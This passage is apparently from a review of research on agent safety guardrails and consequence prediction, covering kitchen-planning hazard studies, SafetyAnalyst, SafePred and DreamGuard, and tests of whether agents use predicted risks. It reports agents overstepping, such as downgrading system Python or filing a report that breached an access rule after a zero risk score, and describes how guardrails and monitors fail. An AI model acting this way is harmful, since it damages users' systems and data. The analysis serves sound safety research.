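| Gemini 3 Flash | 32%, 29%, 24% | 0.50, 0.74, 0.37 | 1.97, 2.27, 1.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29%, 16%, 20% | 1.06, 0.26, 0.30 | 2.64, 1.90, 0.54 |
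| Llama 3.3 70B | 52%, 46%, 43% | 1.09, 1.04, 0.92 | 5.44, 5.72, 4.38 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48%, 42%, 35% | 1.66, 1.60, 1.23 | 4.88, 5.50, 1.66 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 46%, 39%, 37% | 1.73, 1.35, 1.32 | 4.42, 4.37, 4.12 |

Foresight led to fewer immediate failures per plan than the checklist for every model, and the difference was large for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2. Gemini 3 Flash was a partial exception. Foresight cut its immediate failures per plan by almost half, but the share of its plans with at least one such failure rose from 66% to 75%.

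The results for latent failures are much closer. The checklist left fewer affected plans for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and foresight left fewer for the other four models. The gaps are two to seven plans in 100, from one run each, and most are small enough to be due to chance. Lu and colleagues tested whether foresight's improvement over the basic prompt was significant for GPT-5.4, but they didn't test the difference between foresight and the checklist.

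With the two stronger models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the checklist did slightly better than foresight only because foresight left another three and four plans, respectively, whose latent failures were all reversible. Each remedy left 14 plans with an irreversible failure for GPT-5.4 and 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The difference may come from the wording, since the checklist requires checking whether the stove, oven, grill and water are off, while foresight requires checking only whether all objects are in "the proper and safe state". If so, adding a sentence from the checklist to foresight could close the gap without changing the order of checking.

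### What else differed between the remedies

The two models that improved most were also set to reason more when using foresight. GPT-5.4 ran at low reasoning effort with the basic prompt and at high effort with foresight, and Claude Opus 4.6 had extended thinking turned on only for foresight. The paper lists no such change for the checklist, so part of foresight's lead with these models may come from thinking longer.

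The other four models kept the same settings, so their results better show the effect of the prompt. Their share of plans with latent failures fell by 8 to 13 percentage points with foresight. DeepSeek V3.2's immediate failures also fell by two thirds, so the prompt can help a lot without a higher reasoning setting.

The checklist was at a further disadvantage because its prompt prohibited any reasoning or explanation, so a model with thinking turned off had to correct a long plan without writing down what it had found. Foresight may have had a similar problem, since its instructions are to simulate each step "mentally" and then output a list of actions. Without a written trace, nobody can confirm that the model checked the actions one by one.

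A reviewer can see the later steps of a plan but may have to rearrange half of it to change one action. With foresight, the model can change an action before later ones depend on it. In GPT-5.4's basic plan for one task, the agent put raw bacon in the pan at step 16, picked up bread with unwashed hands at step 46, and never turned off the stove. In the foresight plan, it picked up the bread at step 6 and the bacon at step 27, and turned off the stove at step 52.

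Handling the bread first was a good solution, but the model would not have found it by checking each action in isolation. Picking up bread at step 6 is safe whether or not bacon comes later, and a check at step 46 could only have led the model to have the agent wash its hands. To see that the bread should come first, the model needed a rough idea of the rest of the plan.

Stepwise checking does badly if it doesn't account for earlier steps. *PlanGuard* (2026) used 50 pairs of household plans in which the unsafe plan contained only steps that looked safe on their own. The stepwise method compared every step with a picture of the room before the plan began. A detector trained on whole plans did better when given the complete plan. This is to be expected, because a picture from before the first step cannot show a board that got dirty during that step. A stepwise checker that updated its picture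 after each step would not have this problem.

### Tracking states without knowing the hazards

To find out which part of foresight helped, Lu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the instructions for tracking states and those for checking safety separately. These are the failures per plan:

| Prompt | All latent | Reversible latent | Irreversible latent | Immediate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1.11 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 1.75 |
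| With state tracking | 1.13 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| With safety checks | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 1.57 |
| With both | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.47 |

State tracking cut immediate failures by 61% but had no overall effect on latent ones. Safety checks halved the latent failures and had little effect on the immediate ones. So predicting each action's effects was not enough to reveal hidden hazards, and the model also needed guidance on what to look for.

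The rules that the models received may explain why. The paper's definition of "grab" lists one effect, that the agent now holds the object, but the checking program also treats the agent's hands as contaminated after they touch raw bacon. A model could apply the listed effects perfectly and still miss the contamination. The prompt's rules omitted this hazard, so the model had to add it from its own knowledge of food. The safety checks helped it do so by naming hazards directly, including the use of one board for both raw meat and vegetables.

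Adding state tracking to the safety checks seems to have helped with reversible hazards. Reversible latent failures fell from 0.23 to 0.04 per plan, while irreversible ones barely changed. A model that tracks which appliances are on is more likely to turn them off, provided it also checks for hazards. But the full method ran at high reasoning effort. If the version with only safety checks ran at low effort, the extra reasoning could explain some of the improvement.

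GPT-5.4's latent failures also fell, from 1.11 to 0.64 per plan, when the prompt included a few examples of such failures but no instruction to check each action. Both results suggest that much of the benefit comes from the content of the prompt, so a comparison of search orders would have to keep that content the same.

### Feedback that leaves out the hazard

An agent can also look at the result of each action before choosing the next. Lu and colleagues tested two such methods, *ReAct* and *Inner Monologue*, with GPT-5.4. In both, the checking program reported the state of the kitchen after every step.

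| Method | Immediate failures per plan | Latent failures per plan | Plans free of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 1.75 | 1.11 | 13% |
| ReAct | 0.06 | 1.98 | 10% |
| Inner Monologue | 0.28 | 1.91 | 15% |
| Foresight | 0.47 | 0.34 | 54% |

Feedback almost eliminated immediate failures, because the agent learned at once when it could not do something, such as pick up an egg when its hands were full. But latent failures rose by more than 70%. When the agent slices vegetables on a contaminated board, the action succeeds, so the feedback gives it no reason to stop.

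This explains why latent failures did not fall, but not why they rose. Lu and colleagues suggest that an agent takes extra actions as it recovers from immediate failures, and that each one is another chance to spread contamination or leave an appliance on. Their results are consistent with this explanation but do not test it. Counting latent failures per action would show whether the agents became more careless or only took more actions. Most of the increase was in reversible failures, which rose from 0.56 to 1.22 per plan with ReAct, while irreversible ones rose from 0.55 to 0.76.

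The researchers also tried RAP, a planner that uses Monte Carlo tree search with a language model as its world model. After 50 rounds of search, its plans were two or three steps long, but the tasks needed about 25. None of the plans succeeded, so the result doesn't show whether a tree search that reached the end of a recipe would catch more hazards.

### Newer household tests

Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026), in *CAPSafe*, tested nine other models on 243 household tasks, with 12 potential hazards per task on average. They measured success and safety separately, which *SIMMER* does not. The table gives the share of plans without any hazard, and in brackets the share that were both safe and successful:

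| Model | Basic prompt | With safety examples and guidelines | With a review of the plan added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 30% (25%) | 61% (53%) | 70% (48%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31% (26%) | 61% (54%) | 72% (64%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% (36%) | 79% (76%) | 85% (78%) |

Telling these models about hazards helped more than the review that followed, in line with the ablation in *SIMMER*. The review made plans safer for eight of the nine models, but all nine then completed fewer tasks. For GPT-5-mini, this loss outweighed the gain in safety. Hazards can therefore drop after a review partly because some plans no longer complete the task.

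Farag and colleagues saw no significant improvement from ReAct in preliminary tests. They suspect that feedback added little because the models already had a full description of the room. They also separated hazards that arise during a plan from those that remain afterward. Across the models, 67% of unsafe plans had hazards only during execution. For Gemini 3 Pro, 62% of unsafe plans were unsafe because of what they left behind, such as an open fridge or a running tap. A better planner may therefore need a different check from a weaker one.

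A model may identify a hazard but fail to deal with it. In *SafetyALFRED*, Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave models written descriptions of hazardous kitchens. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 92.5% of the hazards when asked about them, but dealt with only 60.1% while carrying out a task.

The gap persists in current models. In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models control a simulated robot in 91 scenes where following the instruction would cause harm. GPT-6 Astra judged 89% of the instructions risky when asked, but when controlling the robot, it refused because of the danger in 57% of episodes and caused harm in 39%. Claude Fable 5.2 caused harm in 26% and Gemini 4 Argon in 24%. Most of these hazards follow directly from one action, so the rates are not comparable with those for cooking plans.

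The poisoning scenes come closest to a latent failure. The robot puts a closed bottle of medicine within a baby's reach, and nothing happens until the baby opens it. Across all twelve models, the agents caused harm in 61% of these scenes and mentioned the hazard in only 8%.

Chang and colleagues also tried two changes to the prompt. Asking the agents to write brief reasoning before acting made almost no difference (harm was 41.0% with the reasoning and 39.5% without it). Reminding them that the people and animals in the pictures were living beings reduced harm from 37.4% to 30.4%.

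## Systems that make a language model list consequences in a fixed order

The prompts in the cooking study specified what models should check, but a prompt can also set the order in which a model lists consequences. SafetyAnalyst does this for chatbot requests, starting with the people an answer could affect. SafePred does it for an agent that operates a computer, starting with the next screen. A newer system, DreamGuard, scores risks at two distances without writing a list.

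### SafetyAnalyst: people first

Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *SAFETYANALYST*, describe a system, first released in 2024, that decides whether a chatbot should answer a request. A language model assumes that the chatbot gives a helpful answer and works through these steps:

1. List all stakeholders, meaning the people, groups and organizations that the answer may affect.
2. Take one stakeholder and list the actions that might harm them.
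3. Take one of those actions and list all its harmful effects on that stakeholder. Rate each for likelihood (low, medium or high), severity (minor, significant, substantial or major) and immediacy (immediate or downstream).
4. List the actions that might benefit the same stakeholder, and list and rate their effects in the same way.
5. Repeat for every action and every stakeholder.

The output is a "harm-benefit tree". In one example, a user asks what led to the Rwandan genocide, and the stakeholders include the user, survivors and historians. One branch for the user leads from violent content to brief emotional distress, which the model rates as unlikely, minor and immediate.

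This order mixes breadth-first and depth-first search. The model first lists all the stakeholders, then works through them one at a time. If the budget ran out halfway, the last stakeholders would be listed without any effects. For a harmful request, SafetyAnalyst's full tree has on average 15 stakeholders, 3.9 harmful actions for each stakeholder and 3.6 effects for each action, or roughly 210 harmful effects.

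However, the tree is shallow, because "downstream" is only a label and the model never lists what a downstream effect would cause in turn. In the disk-space example, the model could list the faulty sales report as a downstream effect, but there is no step in which it works out that the failed script would cause the faulty report.

The system also takes harmful actions from a published list of risk categories, and effects from 15 categories such as death, financial loss and damage to ecosystems. Any success could therefore be due to the categories rather than the order.

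### From ratings to one score

A separate formula turns the ratings into a harmfulness score:

*H* = Σ *γ* · *W*(action) · *W*(likelihood) · *W*(severity) · *W*(immediacy).

The sum covers every effect of every action on every stakeholder. The weights lie between 0 and 1. *γ* discounts downstream effects and benefits, and benefits count as negative. If *H* is above zero, the system classifies the request as unsafe. The researchers chose the 28 weights and discounts that best fitted 500 requests, half of them harmful.

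One test request is a question about how phishing scams work. The largest harm, to the social standing of people at risk of phishing, adds 0.21 to the score, and two financial losses add 0.07 each. The three largest benefits, all from better information, subtract 0.13 each. The total over all effects is −0.05, so the system classifies the request as safe.

Under the fitted weights, effects with a low likelihood (below 30%) count for almost nothing. So do minor harms, while all higher levels of severity count equally. The kind of effect has no weight of its own, so a likely death adds no more than a likely and significant financial loss from the same type of action. A checker with these weights could list a 20% chance of losing the only copy of the invoices and still approve the deletion. Developers can change the weights by hand.

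### How SafetyAnalyst performed

Li and colleagues had larger models write trees for about 19,000 requests, then used the trees to train two small models, one for harms and one for benefits. They measured F1, a score that combines the share of harmful requests a system catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. SafetyAnalyst averaged 81.2 out of 100 on public benchmarks. WildGuard, the best specialized filter with a full set of results, averaged 71.7, and GPT-4 averaged 81.6 without building a tree. SafetyAnalyst took about 6 seconds per request, compared with 0.2 seconds for WildGuard.

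Whether an effect was labeled immediate or downstream made little difference to the score. Randomly shuffling those labels changed F1 from 90.9 to 90.5 on one set of requests and from 88.8 to 89.3 on another, while shuffling the likelihood labels lowered it to 82.0 and 76.6. Shuffling moved only the labels and left the effects in the tree, so the small change in F1 doesn't show that later effects are unimportant.

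Human raters found 76.5% of the listed stakeholders plausible but only 54.4% of the harmful effects. When the request was to persuade parents to feed honey to babies, which can cause botulism, the system missed the physical harm to the babies. Physical health risks were one of its categories, so a fixed order and a suitable checklist were not enough to catch this harm.

Later papers report similar weaknesses. *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (2025) describes models that react to risky wording and neglect the consequences of their answers. *SAFARI* (2026) tested nine newer models on industrial hazard analysis and found them better at suggesting hazards than at rating the risks. Having the models write out their causal reasoning first had limited benefits, which varied by task.

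### SafePred: the next screen, then the long term

*SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) begins with an observed case in which an agent setting up a project changed the computer's base Python version to get the code running. The change looked like a harmless upgrade, but the computer's package managers and other important services depended on the old version. Repairing such damage can require reinstalling the whole system.

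SafePred checks each action before the agent carries it out. Its world model is a language model that receives the task, a text description of the screen, the proposed action, the current plan, up to seven recent steps and a list of safety policies. It then works in this order:

1. Predict what will change on the screen, such as a window opening or a setting changing.
2. Assess the long-term impact, including whether the action advances the task, blocks later steps or causes changes that are hard to undo.
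3. Decide whether the action violates any of the policies.
4. If it does, explain why and suggest a safer way to do the task.

The output is a record with fields for the change on the screen, the long-term impact, the violated policies, the advice and a risk score. In the published examples, a score above 0.7 blocks the action, and the agent has to propose another. In one example, the world model predicted that the agent would type the word "password" when a command asked for the administrator's password, and it gave the action a score of 0.8. On its next attempt, the agent waited for the user to enter the password.

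### Why SafePred skips the steps between

SafePred covers the first level of the tree and then skips to a summary of what may happen much later. Chen and colleagues chose this because world models usually learn to predict only the next state, and their predictions drift over many steps. The environment can also change during the task, for example if an attacker plants instructions on a page the agent has yet to open. A simulation with a fixed horizon cannot reliably cover such risks.

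A long chain of predictions becomes less reliable with each link. Predicting the fourth effect directly is not necessarily more accurate, because that effect still depends on the three before it. Leaving those three out also makes a mistaken link harder to spot.

The experiments don't settle this, since none of the versions they compare simulates several steps. Simulating later steps did improve the choice of the first one in Wang and colleagues' graph-search tasks, but the graph determined which steps were possible there, while SafePred's world model has to predict them.

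### Short-term and long-term prediction

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on two benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the agent. OS-Harm covers desktop tasks in which the agent may misbehave or encounter a prompt injection, which is text planted to make it follow an attacker's instructions. WASP consists of prompt injections on websites. HarmonyGuard, the strongest competing method on WASP, judges actions without predicting their consequences.

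| Guardrail | OS-Harm: followed policies | OS-Harm: completed task | WASP: followed policies | WASP: completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

The paper highlights SafePred's 21.4-point lead over HarmonyGuard in completed tasks on WASP, but it classes every WASP attack as a short-term risk, so the lead is not evidence that SafePred predicts distant harms. OS-Harm tasks also took about three times as long with SafePred as without a guardrail.

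A better test is the 44 OS-Harm tasks that the researchers classed as long-term risks, such as changing permissions or editing code in ways that could cause trouble later. They ran these tasks with parts of SafePred removed:

| Version | Followed policies (of 44) | Completed task (of 44) |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 41 | 10 |
| Full SafePred | 44 | 11 |
| Without short-term prediction | 42 | 8 |
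| Without long-term prediction | 41 | 10 |

The counts follow from the paper's percentages, with one correction. The paper gives the full system's completion rate on these tasks as 35%, but that is its rate for all 100 OS-Harm tasks. Of those 35 completed tasks, 24 carried short-term risks and 11 did not.

Chen and colleagues conclude that long-term prediction helps more than short-term prediction. On these tasks, removing long-term prediction led to one more policy violation, but removing short-term prediction led to two fewer completed tasks. Such small differences could easily be due to chance. Even without any guardrail, the agent followed the policies in 41 tasks, so there was little room to improve. No version made the long-term prediction first, so the experiment doesn't test whether order matters.

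### DreamGuard: two scores and no list

Harm can also build up over several actions. An agent might find an internal file, move it to a shared folder and later create a public link to that folder. Each action looks routine, but together they leak the file. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed for such cases.

DreamGuard keeps a numerical summary of everything the agent has done. Before each action, it predicts how the action would change the summary and calculates two scores, which estimate whether the action would do harm directly and whether the run is heading toward harm.

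To train the second score, the researchers gave a step that comes *d* steps before the first hazardous action the target value

*e*^(−(*d* − 1)/1.5)

for *d* up to 3. The values are 1, 0.51 and 0.26 for one, two and three steps before the hazard, and 0 for anything earlier. These steps are actions by the agent, not links in a chain of effects. If a single deletion leads to a failed script, a faulty report and a bad order, that still counts as one step.

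DreamGuard combines the direct score with two running averages of the second score so that weak warnings add up. If all three are 0.3 and have full weight, the combined score is 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66, whereas their average would be 0.3. A high enough direct score blocks the action, and a high enough combined score puts it on hold.

DreamGuard flagged 96.3% of unsafe runs and 3.7% of safe ones on SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk builds up over several steps. DreamGuard had learned from other runs in the same benchmark, and the percentages suggest only about 27 test runs of each kind. On three other benchmarks, it flagged 74–77% of unsafe runs and 10–29% of safe ones.

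Lin and colleagues also tested SafePred on SafetyDrift, where it flagged 37.0% of unsafe runs and 44.4% of safe ones. They then tried both systems on a live agent using GPT-5.1:

| Guardrail | Unsafe tasks handled safely (of 48) | Harmless tasks completed (of 52) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 49 |
| SafePred | 20 | 35 |
| DreamGuard | 35 | 47 |

The developers of a rival system ran this comparison, but SafePred's results in it are much weaker than in its own paper. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) also reports uneven gains from this type of guardrail.

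On one benchmark, DreamGuard flagged 77.2% of unsafe runs with both scores and 37.5% without its direct score. Removing the second score instead raised the figure to 83.4%, but also raised false alarms on safe runs from 9.8% to 24.9%. The benchmark consists mainly of immediate hazards, so it is a poor test of how much the second score helps with slower ones.

DreamGuard takes about 0.025 seconds per check, compared with more than 7 seconds for SafePred. But DreamGuard's output is a decision based on numbers, so when it puts a deletion on hold, the user doesn't learn whether the problem is the invoices or the nightly script.

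### The same action in both templates

Suppose an agent is about to change a computer's base Python version. A colleague's program and a nightly backup on the same computer both need the old version. SafetyAnalyst's template can cover this if the chatbot's answer is replaced with the agent's action. These invented entries show how a model might fill it in:

- Stakeholders: the user, the colleague, the system administrator
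- Action that may harm the colleague: removing software that the colleague's program needs
- Effect: financial loss from a day without the program (high likelihood, significant, immediate)

A SafePred record for the same action might contain:

- Change on the screen: the terminal shows the new Python version
- Long-term impact: the project can run, but system tools may fail and the old version may be hard to restore
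- Violated policies: none, unless a policy covers changes to system software

The templates direct attention to different hazards:

| Hazard | SafetyAnalyst's template | SafePred's template |
|---|---|---|
| The colleague's program stops working | Prompts for it once the colleague is on the list | Leaves it to chance |
| The agent can't install packages it needs later | Leaves it to chance | Prompts for it as an obstacle to the task |
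| The old version is hard to restore | Prompts for it indirectly, through the severity rating | Prompts for it directly |
| The nightly backup fails | Leaves it to chance | Leaves it to chance |
| A disk fails next month and there is no recent backup | Has no step from the failed backup to this loss | Has no step from the failed backup to this loss |

SafePred's prompt defines long-term impact as impact on the agent's task. The backup can fail without affecting the task or the screen, so the model has to predict that failure without being prompted to. SafetyAnalyst's model might include the backup when it lists effects on the administrator, but only if it has information that the backup uses Python or guesses that it does. A policy against changing system software would stop the action even if nobody had predicted the backup's failure.

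The templates also treat combined effects differently. SafetyAnalyst adds effects up one by one, so its score can't reflect that losing both the invoices and their version history is worse than the sum of the two losses. SafePred's world model receives the agent's recent steps and could detect that the agent had already deleted the history, but its prompt has no separate step for comparing effects.

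### Tests of listing order

SafetyAnalyst and SafePred differ in their categories, output length and purpose, so comparing their results would not isolate the effect of order. A search of preprints found no study that varies only the order in which a language model lists consequences or hazards. The search did not cover work published elsewhere.

The closest experiment uses logic puzzles with several correct answers, where the order of the search determines which answer it finds first. Suppose Ann and Ben must live in different houses, numbered 1 and 2. A search that tries house 1 first will put whichever person it places first in that house.

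Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, gave models larger puzzles of this kind, in which five items each had to take a different value. Without instructions about search order, the models kept returning the same solution. The researchers then told them which item to consider first and which value to try first, and to keep the first choice that led to a complete solution. In the five models tested this way, the share of answers that matched the first solution under the new order rose by 39 to 91 percentage points. On logic puzzles in everyday language, it rose by 27 to 80 points.

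Search order can therefore strongly affect which answer a language model gives. But the models had to give one solution and stop, much like a checker that rejects a plan at the first serious hazard. A model that has to list every hazard would keep searching, and might produce the same list with either search order.

The models could also find solutions they rarely gave. In puzzles with six solutions, the least common one made up 4% to 10% of answers. When extra facts ruled out the other five, the models found it at least 95% of the time. Similarly, a model may be able to identify a hazard missing from its list if a checklist mentions it. Shuffling the puzzle or the search order between requests made the answers more varied, but not on a calendar task. Listing hazards in several different orders might cover more of them than repeating one order, but Hou and Tang did not test hazards.

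*Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) found that models working through long inputs mention early items more often than later ones, and cover a smaller share of the items as the input grows. If the same happens with lists a model writes itself, the last stakeholders in a long list may get less attention than the first.

Researchers have also used breadth-first search to build diagrams of cause and effect with language models. In *Efficient Causal Graph Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2024), a model first picks the variables that none of the others cause, then names the direct effects of each variable in turn. *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (2026) notes that this takes far fewer questions than asking about every pair, but commits the model to each answer as it goes. For the largest diagram in the 2024 paper, which has 221 variables,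 the breadth-first method takes about 222 questions, while asking about every pair would take 24,310.

The search needs fewer queries because each one covers all of a variable's effects. A depth-first search using the same queries would save just as many. The model also receives the full list of variables in advance, whereas an agent has to think of the nightly script on its own.

Any test of listing order would also need to control how much the model writes. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) had language models do a hazard analysis and varied only the length of the system description they received. Measured coverage rose and fell with how much the models wrote, and adjusting for that amount removed most of the variation.

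## Tests of whether predicted consequences are accurate and used

The tests of SafePred and DreamGuard mostly measured how safely an agent behaved with a guardrail. A poor result can mean the predictions were wrong or the agent made little use of them. Two studies from November 2026 distinguish these possibilities by changing the predictions an agent receives.

### Prediction as advice and as a constraint

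*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, by Zhao, Liu and colleagues, compares three settings:

- No prediction: the agent chooses an action and carries it out.
- Advice: the agent can ask a world model about an action it is considering, but doesn't have to ask or follow the answer.
- Constraint: the world model checks the agent's proposed actions, and a program blocks those that look too risky. The agent then has to propose something else, which goes through the same check.

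Chen and colleagues designed SafePred to predict an action's immediate result and then summarize later risks without simulating the steps in between. In the main experiments, the same language model served as the agent and as the world model that made these predictions.

The agents worked in two simulated environments. The digital one comes from *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) and has 210 tasks in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and software engineering. The requests are harmless, but the agent can reach tools and files it has no permission to use, and it may hold information it must not pass on. Each violation lowers the agent's safety adherence score, which ranges from 0 to 100.

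The household environment is *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which has 161 scenarios with 388 risks. It checks safety during the task as well as at the end. If the agent puts an apple on a dirty plate and then wipes the plate, the final scene looks fine but the run counts as unsafe.

Each cell gives the results for no prediction, advice and constraint, in that order:

| Model | Digital tasks: safety adherence | Digital tasks: completion score | Household tasks: completed safely |
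|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8, 73.4, 85.1 | 83.6, 84.4, 82.4 | 23.0%, 24.2%, 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5, 70.1, 72.2 | 88.1, 88.2, 88.2 | 20.4%, 20.0%, 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4, 62.5, 74.5 | 85.7, 84.2, 77.3 | 28.3%, 28.9%, 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5, 75.1, 78.3 | 89.8, 83.3, 85.2 | 27.5%, 22.0%, 26.0% |

Constraint raised safety adherence on the digital tasks for all four models, by 2.7 to 10.1 points, but on the household tasks it helped only Gemini. It used about 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text that models read and write) as no prediction on the digital tasks, and 3.2 times as many on the household tasks.

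Advice had mixed effects, partly because the agents seldom asked for it. They asked in 25% to 47% of digital runs and at most 16% of household runs. GPT-5.6-Terra never asked on household tasks, yet its rate of safe completion on them was 5.5 percentage points lower than in the no-prediction setting. The content of the advice cannot have caused that drop, so household differences of this size may be due to chance.

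The digital results for Qwen3.5-27B are firmer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues also paired this agent with two other world models and report a separate no-prediction score for each pairing. The three scores (76.8, 77.4 and 78.8) give a rough idea of how much the score varies by chance. In all three pairings, advice lowered adherence by 3.4 to 5.9 points and constraint raised it by 2.7 to 8.3 points.

Recorded runs suggest why a world model's advice might do harm. In one, an agent asked the world model about a compliance report it was about to file. The world model found no violations and returned a risk score of zero, and the agent filed the report. The evaluator then recorded a breach of an access rule. In two other runs, agents also took a score of zero as confirmation and carried out the action they had already prepared. Zhao, Liu and colleagues selected these cases as illustrations, so the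 cases don't show how often this happens.

### Predicting a later step directly or through the steps before it

The same paper tests whether models predict later risks better by following a chain. The researchers stopped each recorded run at some point and asked a model whether a particular later action would be risky. The model received the history so far and the next action, but not the actions after that. The horizon is how many actions ahead the judged action is, so horizon 1 is the next action itself. The digital tests went up to horizon 6 and the household tests up to horizon 3.

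Suppose an agent inspects an internal report, drafts a public summary, publishes a version that contains personal details, and then acknowledges that the job is done. Starting from the inspection, the correct answers for horizons 1 to 4 are safe, safe, risky and safe. The models made their predictions in two ways:

- In direct prediction, the model judges the risk at horizon 3 without first working out what happens at horizons 1 and 2.
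- In iterative prediction, it predicts each step in turn and uses those predictions to judge the risk at horizon 3.

Iterative prediction is single-chain search, since the model follows only one possible future. Direct prediction skips to a chosen distance into the future. Neither lists all the possibilities at one level, so this does not test breadth-first search.

The researchers measured accuracy, the share of all answers that were correct, and recall, the share of risky actions that the model flagged. The two can differ widely. If 10 of 100 actions are risky and a model flags only two of them, with no false alarms, its accuracy is 92% but its recall is 20%. The researchers also checked whether the model named a rule that the action broke.

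Whether direct or iterative prediction did better depended on the model, the measure and the horizon. For Qwen3.5-27B on digital tasks with the full safety rules, iterative prediction was more accurate at horizon 6, but direct prediction caught more of the risky actions and was better at naming the broken rules. Iterative prediction was more accurate because it raised fewer false alarms. A checker that has to catch hazards would do better with direct prediction in this case.

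However, that difference may not come from following the chain. At horizon 1 there are no earlier steps to predict, so the two methods should perform equally well, but direct prediction already had higher accuracy and recall. The wording of the requests or chance must explain that lead, and either could also explain some of the difference at horizon 6.

The prediction horizon had a clearer effect than the prediction method. For several models, recall fell sharply after horizon 1 while accuracy stayed fairly steady. Qwen3.5-27B's recall on digital tasks was lower at every later horizon than at horizon 1, with both methods and both sets of rules it received. But Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, kept fairly stable recall with direct prediction, and some models' recall recovered at later horizons on household tasks.

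Performance also depended on knowing the rules. On household tasks, models often had high accuracy but low recall, especially when they received only general safety guidance or rules from other tasks. Similarly, with the cooking plans, tracking the state of the kitchen did little to help models detect latent failures unless the prompt also described what to look for.

The test may understate models' foresight because they had to guess the agent's next action as well as its consequences, and place each risk at exactly the right step. A model that expected the personal details to leak at horizon 4 instead of horizon 3 would get both answers wrong, even though its warning would have been useful.

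As with DreamGuard, the steps are the agent's actions, not links in a chain of effects, so the results provide little evidence of how well a model can trace the consequences of a single deletion.

### How errors build up along a chain

Li, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Myopic World Models*, give a formula for the most that errors can grow when a model feeds its own predictions back in. Suppose each one-step prediction is off by at most *ε*, and each step multiplies any existing error by at most *L*. After *K* steps, the error is at most

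*ε*(1 + *L* + *L*² + … + *L*^(*K* − 1)).

Over six steps, the limit is 6*ε* if *L* is 1, about 21*ε* if *L* is 1.5, and just under 2*ε* if *L* is 0.5. So errors along a chain can grow quickly, but they stay small if differences tend to even out. Direct prediction avoids this feedback, but the model has to learn how a series of actions leads to a result, which gets harder as the series gets longer.

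Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, compared the two methods using the same base model and training data. Unlike in the guardrail study, the models received the full list of future actions, so they had to predict only the results. The environments were a simulated company (CEO-Bench), a set of text adventures (Jericho) and simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld). Higher scores are better, but the scales differ between environments:

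| Environment | Steps ahead | Step by step | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO-Bench | 1, 5, 10 | 92.5, 84.3, 70.3 | 89.0, 82.7, 74.8 |
| Jericho | 1, 10, 20 | 38.0, 20.3, 15.1 | 31.3, 21.3, 20.2 |
| ScienceWorld | 1, 5, 10 | 94.5, 84.7, 73.7 | 97.0, 91.2, 79.6 |

Step-by-step prediction did better at short horizons in two environments, and direct prediction did better at long horizons in all three. But the method with the best averages also wrote out the intermediate steps, listing the changes caused by every action in a single pass. A program then applied those changes to the starting state. On CEO-Bench, this method scored 81.7 at ten steps. Even at the stage when it had the same kind of training as a comparable direct method, it averaged 86.6 across horizons, compared with 83.5 for the direct method. Writing out the intermediate steps can therefore help, at least in models trained to do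 it.

Wang and colleagues also added a false fact to the starting state, that the company was losing an extra $5,000 a week. This lowered a step-by-step model's score by 11.1 points on average, and the drop was as large at ten steps as at one. The single-pass model's score fell by only 1.7 points, but that model had also received more training.

Except for Qwen-AgentWorld, the models in the guardrail study were general-purpose language models rather than models built for prediction, and this may affect which method suits them. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026), models predicted whether prices on a betting market would rise, fall or stay the same over 24 hours. When the models were also given information about what other traders did, a version of Qwen3-8B trained on market records was right 63.8% of the time when forecasting directly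 and 61.2% when forecasting hour by hour. GPT-6-Luna, which had no such training, was right 35.6% of the time directly and 57.4% hour by hour. However, the hourly method had more information, because it also received the actual trading activity for each hour.

Other people's decisions can affect the accuracy of predictions more than the method does. Ni and colleagues also tested predictions in the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players move at the same time. The trained Qwen3-8B predicted five steps in a row, using each prediction as input for the next. After the fifth step, it scored 94.1 out of 100 when it was given the other players' orders and 55.4 when it wasn't. So in the disk-space example, it should be easier to predict that a nightly script will fail than how a manager will react to the faulty report.

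Long chains of predictions can stay accurate. *From Word to World* (2025) found that most multi-step plans made inside a trained text world model worked in the real environment, with consistency of 91% to 96% in three structured environments. Predictions drifted more in open-ended ones. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, concludes that independent errors at each step are a useful starting assumption but not an established law. Runs tend either to go well or to fail badly. The earlier calculation, which gave every link a 0.9 chance of being right, also simplifies by treating errors as independent.

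### Corrupted and verified predictions

To test whether agents use the content of predictions, Zhao, Liu and colleagues altered what the world model returned in the constraint setting. If an agent was about to publish a draft with personal details, the prediction would normally include a warning that this breaks a rule and that the details should be removed first. The researchers removed this explanation, damaged its key words, or replaced it with unrelated text or filler. They also reversed the prediction, so that risky actions looked safe and safe ones risky. Finally, they replaced the prediction with a test of the action in a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment.

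The table gives safety adherence, then the completion score, on the digital tasks:

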